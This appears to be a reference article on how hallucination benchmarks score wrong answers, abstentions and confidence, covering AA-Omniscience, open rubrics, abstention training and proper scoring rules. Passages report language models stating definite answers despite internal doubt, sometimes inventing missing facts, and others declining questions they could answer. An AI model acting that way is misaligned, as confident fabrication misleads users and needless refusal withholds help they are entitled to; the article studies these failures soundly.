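Claude 4.1 Opus came first even though its accuracy, 36%, was three points below that of Grok 4 and of GPT-5 at its high setting, because it gave fewer wrong answers. It answered about 31% of all questions wrongly, compared with 39% for Grok 4 and 49% for GPT-5. By this reference's calculation, it beats GPT-5 when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.2, and Grok 4 when it is above about 0.4.

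A model that refused every question would have come fourth by net score. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation of the score, but one that rarely matters in practice, because even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. It isn't clear that this is a flaw, though. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a source that is wrong more often than right is worse than no source, at least on questions like these, and ranking it above a model that never answers would be misleading.

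Scores soon rose, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* gives it a net score of 13 and an accuracy of 54%, so it must have been wrong on about 40% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10, with 43% right and about 33% wrong. Claude would overtake Gemini at a penalty of about 1.5 per wrong answer, but both models would then score below zero, so anyone who weighs errors that heavily would do better to use neither for questions this hard.

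By September 2026, the choice of penalty determined the order of two much more closely matched models. Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers had each risen by about 1.8 points, so the net scores were level. The newer model scores higher if the penalty is below 1 and lower if it is above 1. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra later had the highest score on the original questions, 44. Claude Fable 5.1 scored one point lower, even though it had the highest accuracy.

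In October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped the saturated questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The firm says scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the new set with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions, and it abstained or was partially correct on the remaining 9%. The new set is harder for most models, so the change of questions doesn't explain the rise from 4.8 to 67 and may make it look smaller than it would have on the old set.

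Progress is also clear from the error penalty above which the best model would score worse than if it answered nothing. This limit was about 1.15 for Claude 4.1 Opus, a threshold of 54%, and is about 6.6 for Claude Fable 5.2, a threshold of 87%. These figures are this reference's own and apply only to questions as hard as the ones in each set. They also assume that a model would give the same answers whatever the penalty, which open-rubric tests check by stating the penalty in the question.

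### A score that can fall when a model learns more

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which rates models' overall ability, uses accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) as separate components instead of using the net score. Version 5 of the index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%. In version 4, each had a weight of 6.25%, as VentureBeat reported.

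The new weights don't make knowledge twice as important as avoiding errors, although they appear to, because the hallucination rate also depends on accuracy. Its denominator leaves out right answers, so if a model gives more right answers and the same number of wrong ones, the denominator shrinks and the hallucination rate goes up.

The next table starts from Claude Fable 5.2's results and changes one percentage point of its answers at a time. The last column is 0.10 × accuracy + 0.05 × (1 − hallucination rate). The calculations are original to this reference.

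| Change | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57.1% | 0.1004 |
| Abstentions become right answers | 80% | 12% | 8% | 60.0% | 0.1000 |
| Wrong answers become right answers | 80% | 11% | 9% | 55.0% | 0.1025 |
| Wrong answers become abstentions | 79% | 11% | 10% | 52.4% | 0.1028 |

In the second row, the model knows more and makes no more mistakes, but its figure falls. The last two rows are just as odd, since the model gains more by replacing wrong answers with "I don't know" than by replacing them with right answers. No penalty L could produce either result, because if a right answer earns a point and an abstention earns none, turning an abstention into a right answer always raises the score.

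If we write c and i as shares of all questions, a small increase in right answers at the expense of abstentions lowers the combined figure whenever:

i > 2(1 − c)²

At an accuracy of 79%, this happens if the model gets more than about 8.8% of all questions wrong. It can't happen at an accuracy of 50% or less, so it wouldn't have affected any model in the launch results, where accuracy was 39% at most. Under version 4's equal weights, the condition was i > (1 − c)², which Gemini 3 Pro met with 54% right and about 40% wrong. The change to 10% and 5% therefore made the problem rarer but didn't remove it.

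Claude Fable 5.2 falls by only 0.04 points on an index scored out of 100, which wouldn't change anyone's choice of model. The effect matters more when comparing models with very different habits. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top AA-Omniscience result in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and by December one of its settings had the benchmark's lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A hypothetical model with a similar rate might get 55% of the questions right and 2% wrong, and abstain on the other 43%. Its combined figure would be 0.1028, which beats Claude Fable 5.2's 0.1004, although its net score would be only 53 compared with 67. A fixed penalty would rank the two models in that order only if L were above 2.4.

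A penalty that high may be justified, but a reader who sees weights of 10% and 5% is unlikely to guess that the index can favour caution so strongly. Using c − Li with a stated value of L would make the choice of penalty clear and would never lower a model's score for learning something.

### What should set the penalty

If Levi, Lehrer, Field and Kitcher are right, the penalty should depend on what happens to the person who asks. It is the harm a wrong answer does divided by the good a right answer does, both compared with getting no answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a museum closes. A right answer saves them two minutes of searching, and a wrong one makes them waste an hour on a trip. The penalty is 30, so the model should answer only if it is at least 97% sure. In a pub quiz where a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, the penalty is 0 and plain accuracy is the right score.

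Artificial Analysis already treats errors differently in different fields. In its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, a document that passes every other check gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes*, which describes its indices for particular kinds of work, sets aside 5% for avoiding fabricated figures or citations in finance. The legal rule is strict, but it gives a document with a fabricated case the same score as one that fails for some other reason. A law firm that has filed the fabricated case with a court would probably want the document to get a negative score.

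A benchmark can let each user set their own penalty for errors by publishing the shares of right and wrong answers. A hospital could use a penalty of 20 and a quiz team a penalty of 0 on the same data. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and the hallucination rate, which together give the share of wrong answers.

If the weight of an error depends on practical harms such as missed museum visits and mistaken doses, then, as Fallis points out, we can't rank outcomes on purely epistemic grounds, which is a problem for a veritist. Goldman had the same worry about weighting truths by how much they interest people. Wayne Riggs has suggested keeping the weight epistemic by letting the value of understanding determine it.

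There is also an argument for a penalty above 1 that counts only true beliefs. Fallis notes that Goldman doesn't say how to add up knowledge over time, and time makes a difference here. Someone who hears "I don't know" may look elsewhere, while someone who hears a confident falsehood has less reason to. Suppose a fraction q of the people who get no answer go on to find the right one, the rest continue to withhold judgment, and those who get a wrong answer keep believing it. On the trichotomous measure, no answer is eventually worth 0.5 + 0.5q on average, and a wrong answer is still worth 0. (The model is this reference's own.) The penalty is then:

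L = (1 + q) / (1 − q)

If people who know they lack an answer never look further, the penalty for an error is 1, the value implicit in Goldman's account. If half of them find the right answer, the penalty rises to 3, and if 80% do, it rises to 9. So a strict penalty can be justified without appealing to wasted trips or harm to patients, as long as people who know they lack an answer are good at finding one.

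Assuming that nobody ever discovers an error is too pessimistic. Mill defended open discussion because it helps people reach the truth in the end. If half of the people who get no answer find the right one, and a fifth of the people who get a wrong answer learn the truth, the penalty for an error is 2.2 instead of 3. It would fall below 1 only if people who believe something false were more likely to find the truth than people who know that they don't know.

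## When a model should say it does not know

The penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers, but most scoring rules give every non-answer a 0, whatever the reason. A model should reply differently depending on whether it lacks the knowledge, nobody has the knowledge, the question is unclear, or its developer has ruled the subject out.

### Four kinds of non-answer

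| Reason for not answering | Example | What the user could do next |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | When did this album go Gold? | Look somewhere else |
| The question has no known answer, or assumes something false | Why did Napoleon win at Waterloo? | Stop looking, or drop the assumption |
| The question is ambiguous or incomplete | My dog's prescription is 5 mg per kg, so how much do I give her? | Supply the dog's weight |
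| The developer's policy rules out an answer | What is this private citizen's home address? | Accept the refusal, or look somewhere else |

The dog comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright.

These replies do little to raise the person's V-value on the question they asked, but what the person does next can raise it. The previous section's argument for a strict penalty assumed that some people who hear "I don't know" will go on to find the answer. The question of why Napoleon won at Waterloo has no answer to find because its premise is false, so "I don't know" is a poor reply even if it is honest, and it would be better to say that he lost.

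Unlike "I don't know", "nobody knows" is a claim about the world. If a model answers "nobody knows" when asked when an album went Gold, and the date is on record, the answer is false and gives the user a reason to stop looking. A grader that labels this answer "not attempted" misses the error.

Graders mostly ignore why a model didn't answer. Jackson and colleagues tell theirs to mark a response "not attempted" whether the model refuses, says it doesn't know, or asks for more context or tools. If a developer's policy stops a model from answering medical questions, the model will appear to know no medicine and to hallucinate very little. Kirichenko and colleagues set policy refusals aside and sort the remaining cases into six groups: questions with no agreed answer, false premises, answers that may have changed since the model's training, matters of opinion, missing facts, and unclear intentions.

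When a question's intent is unclear, the reply is especially hard to grade because the grader sees only the question and the reply. In OpenAI's example, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones, but nothing in the text shows the mistake.

It can also be hard to tell whether a reply is an answer. In one worked example that Jackson and colleagues give their grader, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, and the correct answer is Carl Ginet. If a model replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as "not attempted".

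Kirichenko and colleagues detect abstentions with a language model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports that its abstention detector failed without warning during trial runs, and that the backup rule would have scored every abstention as a wrong answer.

### Models that answer despite their doubts

Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. They measured how often 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 declined to give a definite answer when they should have. Performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Meta's Llama models, although the largest had about fifty times as many parameters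 as the smallest.

Training two models to reason step by step made them abstain 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even on mathematics and science, where their accuracy had improved. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but fail to say so.

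These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The pattern still needs explaining, because a model that expresses doubt and then answers isn't simply unaware of the problem. The models abstained more when a system prompt described when not to answer, which also suggests that they were already able to abstain.

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem to how researchers score models. Right-or-wrong grading gives errors and abstentions the same score, 0, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0 and even a wild guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". This makes guessing what game theorists call a dominant strategy, one that does best whatever the circumstances.

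"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten benchmarks taken from four influential leaderboards in June 2025, covering science, mathematics, programming, following instructions and general reasoning. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an honest non-answer could still score below a partly invented answer.

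Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and one of the leaderboards belongs to a project with hundreds of other tests, some of which do accept "I don't know". But companies report results on many of these ten when they release a model, so the sample probably reflects what developers paid attention to.

The theorem shows which reply earns the most points, but not that developers train models to earn them. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimize for benchmark scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. Their claim is plausible, but they don't test it.

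There is better evidence that right-or-wrong scoring reduces abstention when it is used in training itself. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained a small Llama model on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The model declined 6% of the questions before training and none afterwards. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a family of models at successive stages of training, and abstention got worse at the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. It is harder to establish how far public leaderboards lead companies to use right-or-wrong rewards.

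### Facts that appear only once

Models produce falsehoods before anyone trains them to answer questions, so scoring can't fully explain these errors. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does this well will make factual errors even if everything it learned from was true. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version, which didn't cover questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

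The proof compares writing with sorting a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. One can sort the pile with a language model by accepting every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when it writes is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when it sorts. Sorting is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model whose training data doesn't include someone's birthday can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones.

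We can estimate how many such facts a model has never seen from how many it saw only once. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, 800 about celebrities who come up repeatedly and 200 about people who come up once. A method due to Alan Turing estimates that about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people who weren't in the text at all. For these people, the model supplies a date because it has learned that one follows "she was born on", and the date is nearly always wrong. The model may well have memorised the 200 birthdays it saw once, which serve here only to estimate how many it never saw.

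The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability in a simplified model of such facts, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, is how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms together come to about 2 percentage points by this reference's calculation. If s is 20%, the model's error rate must be at least 18% minus δ.

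This is a minimum, and errors have other causes. For example, models have often invented references, even though books and articles are usually mentioned in several places. The result also applies only to models whose probabilities match the text they learned from, and later training can change that. As OpenAI points out, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Errors are therefore avoidable, but only if later training teaches the model to abstain, and right-or-wrong scoring teaches it to guess. Few sources mention the facts in question, so users will also have trouble checking them.

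### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. In February 2026 they tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models. They wanted to know whether a benchmark would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

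They first asked the questions without stating a rule. The table shows the results without and with the safeguard, then the net scores (with a penalty of 1) when the question stated the rule. The shares of wrong answers were calculated for this report from the published scores.

| Model | Right, rule unstated | Wrong, rule unstated | Net score, rule unstated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
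| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers by 19 points and its right answers by 10, which is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is above about 0.5. The break-even penalty is lower for the other three models.

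The safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested when the rule was stated. But it also raised every net score when the rule was unstated, so penalizing errors rewards this safeguard even if the model isn't told the rule.

Stating the rule did help in another way, because the models adjusted to it. Telling Grok 4 in the question that errors would be penalized raised its net score from 0.02 to 0.22 without the safeguard. Claude Opus 4.5 had been declining about a third of the questions, and when instructed to guess, it raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. Its ordinary accuracy score had therefore understated what it could recall by nine percentage points. The same instruction put the newer of OpenAI's two small models ahead of o4-mini on accuracy, reversing the order in the previous section.

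When there is no penalty and the model is told to guess, Kalai and colleagues replace the safeguard with a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. They also report gains of one or two points for the safeguard in this condition, but these are evidence for answering twice rather than for abstaining.

Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered no questions. Their instructions were to answer only if they were more than 75% or 90% likely to be right, respectively, but they answered too many doubtful questions.

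Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold. A company that builds a product on a model could state one in its standing instructions, so it is useful to know whether the model would follow them. But an open-rubric test score is a poor estimate of V-value for someone who just types a question, because the model may behave quite differently when it isn't told the scoring rule. Estimating V-value for that person requires a test that doesn't state the rule.

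A model scored under an open rubric could fail because it misjudges its chance of being right, or because it judges correctly and ignores the instruction. A user gets the same wrong answer either way, but a developer would need to know which fault to fix. In the experiment, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, so they weren't ignoring the rule. The safeguard still improved their scores, so comparing two answers gave them information about their reliability that they weren't using. This suggests that poor self-assessment was at least part of the problem.

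Three of the four authors were at OpenAI when they did the work, and the fourth is at Georgia Tech. An AI company has an interest in a theory that other people's benchmarks are partly to blame for hallucination. That is a reason for caution about the causal claim, which they didn't test. It matters less for the theorems, which anyone can check, or for the experiment, whose code and questions are public. The results also don't favor OpenAI, since Google's model scored best and GPT-5 was as overconfident as the others.

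### Applying a penalty without announcing it

In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues tested commercial retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which look up answers in a customer's documents. They applied a penalty of 4 afterwards instead of telling the systems about it beforehand. This measures how a product behaves as customers encounter it.

Every system tested by do Rosario and colleagues received the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified, three times each, along with the same 1,000 documents, one collected for each question. In 18 cases the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these cases to see whether the systems would report that the answer was missing.

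| System | Right | Declined | Answered when the documents didn't say | Score at a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.86 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.79 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.77 |
| No documents (OpenAI model) | 28.6% | 16.0% | n/a | −1.93 |

The three document systems were almost equally reliable when they answered, at 97% to 98%, but they differed in how often they declined to answer. Gemini had the highest accuracy but fell behind OpenAI once errors carried a penalty.

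However, the score treats any answer to the 18 special questions as wrong, even if it is true. Gemini's system answered them 53 times and was right 33 times. Answering is a fault if the customer wants answers only from the documents, but Goldman's measure credits any true answer. If we count true answers to these questions as right, OpenAI still leads at a penalty of 4, but Gemini leads at any penalty below about 1.8 (this reference's own recalculation). The finding by do Rosario and colleagues that OpenAI leads at every penalty from 1 to 9 therefore depends on counting some true answers as errors.

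All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, but their product finished last of the three systems at this penalty, so bias in its favour is less of a worry. The comparison of how often the systems declined is less reliable, because OpenAI's and Gemini's systems had instructions to decline when the documents didn't contain the answer, while CustomGPT.ai's had no such instructions.

### Declining too often

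A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36 when AA-Omniscience launched. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that declined every question would still score 0.

The hallucination rate is even easier to lower by declining to answer. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, at one point in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, followed by G9v3-3B with 12%. Judging by their names, these models have only about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, too few to store many obscure facts. They presumably get such low rates by declining nearly every question, so they give users very few false answers but probably very few correct ones too.

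More capable models can also decline too much. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* tested a method in which a model lists the information it needs, rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if the average is at least 0.9. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, this reduced wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% across eleven models. But about 69% of the abstentions were on questions the same model got right when it had to answer.

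Declining a question one would have got right isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a model is 70% sure of each of ten answers and the threshold for answering is 75%. It should decline all ten, although about seven of its answers would have been right. By this reference's calculation, the method lost about two right answers for each wrong one it prevented, so it is worth using if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 2. On a set of ordinary search questions, where the models were wrong much more often without the method, it is worth using at any penalty above about 0.25. Whether the same caution is excessive can therefore depend on how many of the questions a model knows.

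### Training models to decline

Gao and colleagues found that rewarding a model with the net score, the obvious way to teach it when to decline, can teach it to abstain before it has learned to find right answers. In the usual training method, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the replies that score above that question's average. Early on, the replies to many questions are all either wrong answers or abstentions, so training reinforces the abstentions. Once the model abstains every time, all its replies score the same and it stops learning. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. One model trained this way ended up declining 83% of questions.

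Their alternative makes the reward for abstaining depend on whether the model seems able to answer. If any of its attempts at a question is right, abstaining is penalized as much as a wrong answer. If all of them are wrong, abstaining gets full marks. An earlier stage of training focuses on getting answers right. The table gives their results for a small Llama model on factual questions, with the last column calculated for this reference.

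| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Best of the four if the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | never |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | below 0.5 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Net score as reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | above 1.5 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that their method offers the best trade-off, which is true for a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. At a penalty of 2, the model trained on the net score is still preferable, despite the trap. At a penalty above about 3, never answering beats all four models. Right-or-wrong training still helps users somewhat, because it improved the model's recall of facts and so reduced wrong answers from 55.3% to 43.7%.

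*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a model on examples. The older method trains it to decline questions like those it previously got wrong. On trivia questions, this reduced a mid-sized Gemma model's wrong answers from 22.0% to 6.9%, but also its right answers from 77.0% to 64.3%. The paper's own method trains the model to answer, ask itself a related question, answer again, and decline if the two answers conflict. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, except that the model learns to do the checking itself. One version of the new method gave 74.3% right and 9.7% wrong. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, the older method scores higher only when a wrong answer loses more than about 3.6 points.

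### Looking it up instead

Most of these tests make a model choose between answering from memory and declining, but many chatbots can also search the web. Do Rosario and colleagues found that OpenAI's model, without documents, was right on 28.6% of the questions and wrong on about 55%. With documents, it was right on 94.8% and wrong on about 2%, though each question took about 9 seconds instead of 3 and cost about 5 cents instead of a small fraction of a cent. When a model doesn't know the answer to a question people care about, looking it up is usually much better than saying "I don't know".

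This was close to a best case, since someone had already found a suitable document for each question. Real searches also return irrelevant and unreliable pages. Even with a search engine, Gemini 3 Pro missed about one in six of the harder questions in Google's FACTS suite.

A model that can search still needs to abstain sometimes, because some searches fail. OpenAI notes that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails, and that search may not help with other errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word. For nearly all the wrong answers that Do Rosario and colleagues could trace, the system had retrieved passages that didn't settle the question and answered anyway.

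The option to search also changes when a model should rely on its memory. The following calculation is this reference's own and uses the results for OpenAI's system, counting every true answer as right. At a penalty of 4, searching earns about 0.87 points per question, or 0.77 if the user values the extra time and money at a tenth of a right answer. In that case, a model should answer from memory only if it is more than about 95% sure, compared with 80% if its only alternative is to decline. Declining without searching makes sense only if the user values the time and money a search takes nearly as much as a right answer.

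A test without search is still useful for measuring whether a model can tell when its memory isn't good enough. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this is why models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know relatively little but often admit it, may work well with search tools. But a score of 0 for an abstention is too low if the abstention would have led to a successful search. To account for that in the example above, a benchmark without search would need a penalty of about 21 instead of 4.

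## Degrees of confidence and how to score them

A benchmark that sorts replies into right, wrong and withheld ignores how confidently an answer is stated. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when their local library opened. The benchmark scores "probably 1912" and "certainly 1912" the same, whether the correct date is 1912 or 1921, even though only the first gives the reader a reason to check. Kalai and colleagues chose their three labels for simplicity, and would like benchmarks to handle phrases such as "I would guess" as well.

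Goldman's graded measure looks like a natural way to score confidence because it already uses degrees of belief. Unfortunately, it rewards exaggeration.

### How Goldman's measure rewards exaggeration

Suppose Mary is 70% sure that it will rain tomorrow. Her V-value will be her degree of belief in whatever turns out to be true, so she can work out what to expect:

- If she stays at 0.7, she has a 70% chance of a V-value of 0.7 and a 30% chance of 0.3. Her expected V-value is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.
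- If she becomes certain of rain, she has a 70% chance of 1 and a 30% chance of 0. Her expected V-value is 0.70.

By her own estimate, Mary would do better to become certain, although she has learned nothing new about the weather.

The Brier score, a common way of rating weather forecasts, gives the opposite result. It measures loss, so lower is better. The loss is the square of the gap between someone's degree of belief that it will rain and the truth, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

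- At 0.7, the gap is 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. Mary's expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- At certainty, the gap is 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. Her expected loss is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

| Degree of belief in rain | Expected V-value (higher is better) | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
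| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A scoring rule is proper if people expect their best score when they report their actual degree of belief. The Brier score is proper, but Goldman's measure isn't, because it is linear. Mary thinks rain is more likely than not, and each step towards certainty that it will rain raises her score if it does by as much as it lowers her score if it doesn't, so she expects to score best by reporting certainty.

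This matters for judging chatbots. Suppose a model is 70% sure of each of 100 yes-or-no answers and gets 70 right. If its users start with no opinion and come to share its confidence, their average V-value rises from 0.50 to 0.58. If the developer deletes every "probably" and the users become certain, it rises to 0.70. Goldman's measure therefore gives the developer more credit for hiding the model's doubts. (The example is this reference's own.)

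### Linear and proper measures

Philosophers have argued about which measure to use since the late 1990s, mostly without AI in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* reviews the main arguments. In 1998, James Joyce tried to show from accuracy alone that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. He argued that if a person's degrees of belief break those laws, some other set is more accurate whatever the facts are.

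Joyce's argument fails if inaccuracy is measured linearly. Suppose exactly one of three people took a book. Someone who has 1/3 confidence that each of them is guilty has a total loss of 4/3, because they are 2/3 away from the truth about the culprit and 1/3 away about each of the others. Someone who is certain that all three are innocent has a loss of 1. The second person therefore scores better, even though their beliefs can't all be true.

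Joyce excluded such measures by requiring that if two different sets of beliefs are equally inaccurate, the point halfway between them is more accurate than either. Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that Joyce's reasons support only a weaker requirement, that the halfway point is no less accurate, and proved that this isn't enough for Joyce's conclusion. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew later derived the Brier score by measuring the straight-line distance between a set of beliefs and the truth. But they gave no reason to prefer that distance to the sum of the gaps between each belief and the truth, which is the linear measure.

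Robert Williams and Pettigrew have a more convincing argument, based on a remark by Frank Ramsey about yellow toadstools. Ramsey thought that if someone is going to be equally confident that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best degree of confidence is the proportion that are. If two out of three are, that is 2/3, but under the linear measure it is 1. With two further technical conditions, Ramsey's principle leaves only strictly proper rules, under which reporting one's actual degree of confidence has a better expected score than any other report. A defender of the linear measure could complain that the principle assumes most of what is in dispute, but it is hard to see why it would be best to be certain that a toadstool is unwholesome when it has a one in three chance of being harmless.

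Another argument concerns decisions. Building on a theorem by Mark Schervish, Levinstein shows that if we rate a degree of belief by how well it guides the choices someone might face, averaged over those choices, we get a proper scoring rule. Here is a simple version, worked out for this reference. Suppose acting on a claim costs t if it is false, and failing to act on it costs 1 − t if it is true. Someone who believes the claim to degree x should act whenever x is greater than t. Averaged over every t from 0 to 1, the cost is:

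- (1 − x)²/2 if the claim is true
- x²/2 if the claim is false

This is half the Brier score. The penalties match those of a benchmark that gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so the Brier score in effect tests a model at every confidence threshold.

The Brier score has its own critics. Fallis and Peter Lewis argued in 2016 that it can get worse when someone rules out a falsehood, and Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, connect such cases with the history of science. When there are several possible answers, they add up the squared gaps for all of them. Suppose Mary gives the library's true date, 1912, a probability of 10%, and 1911 and 1913 45% each. She then learns that it wasn't 1913, so 1912 rises to about 18% and 1911 to about 82%. Her Brier loss goes up from 1.22 to 1.34, although she has learned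 something true and nothing false. On Goldman's measure she improves, from 0.10 to 0.18. (The figures are this reference's own.)

*Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* replies that some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others, and proposes weighted rules that reflect this. That would explain a worse score if Mary had ruled out 1913 and moved her belief to 1850. It helps less here, because 1911 and 1913 are each one year off.

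Goldman could answer the objection about exaggeration by saying that V-value is for rating states of mind, not for deciding what to believe. Mary can't make herself certain just because certainty has a higher expected score. But developers can train a model to sound certain, so the objection still applies when the linear measure is used to score chatbots.

A veritist would do better to give up the linear measure of accuracy. Veritism says that accuracy is what matters but leaves open how to measure it. Goldman also holds that any merit in matching one's beliefs to the evidence must come from accuracy. If the evidence supports rain to degree 0.7, a proper measure gives the highest expected accuracy to a degree of belief of 0.7, which explains why that degree is right, whereas Goldman's own linear measure gives it to certainty.

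The logarithmic score is a proper alternative that stays close to Goldman's V-value. It equals −log(x), where x is the degree of belief in the true answer. Like V-value, it ignores how someone divides the rest of their belief among false answers, so Mary's score improves when she rules out 1913. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this score can't support Joyce's argument. The score also gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood. A single such error would make a model's average penalty infinite, so the Brier score is more practical for benchmarks.

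### Measuring calibration

Benchmark makers more often report calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

Two common ways to measure a model's confidence are to ask it for a percentage along with its answer and to ask it the same question many times. If 70 out of 100 replies give 1912, the model's confidence in 1912 is 70%, whatever percentage it states. Asking many times takes more computation, and it doesn't expose a misconception that the model repeats every time.

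Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) uses stated percentages. It has 2,500 expert-level questions, about two-fifths of them in mathematics, so it tests more than factual recall. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report a root-mean-square calibration error. This involves sorting answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

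calibration error = √ Σ (n / N) × (accuracy − confidence)²

Here n is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total number of answers, and Σ sums over the bins. Another common version, expected calibration error, averages the sizes of the gaps without squaring them.

The table combines results from the HLE paper and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies the Claude and Gemini models. The last column, calculated for this reference, adds accuracy and calibration error to give an upper limit on the model's average stated confidence.

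| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
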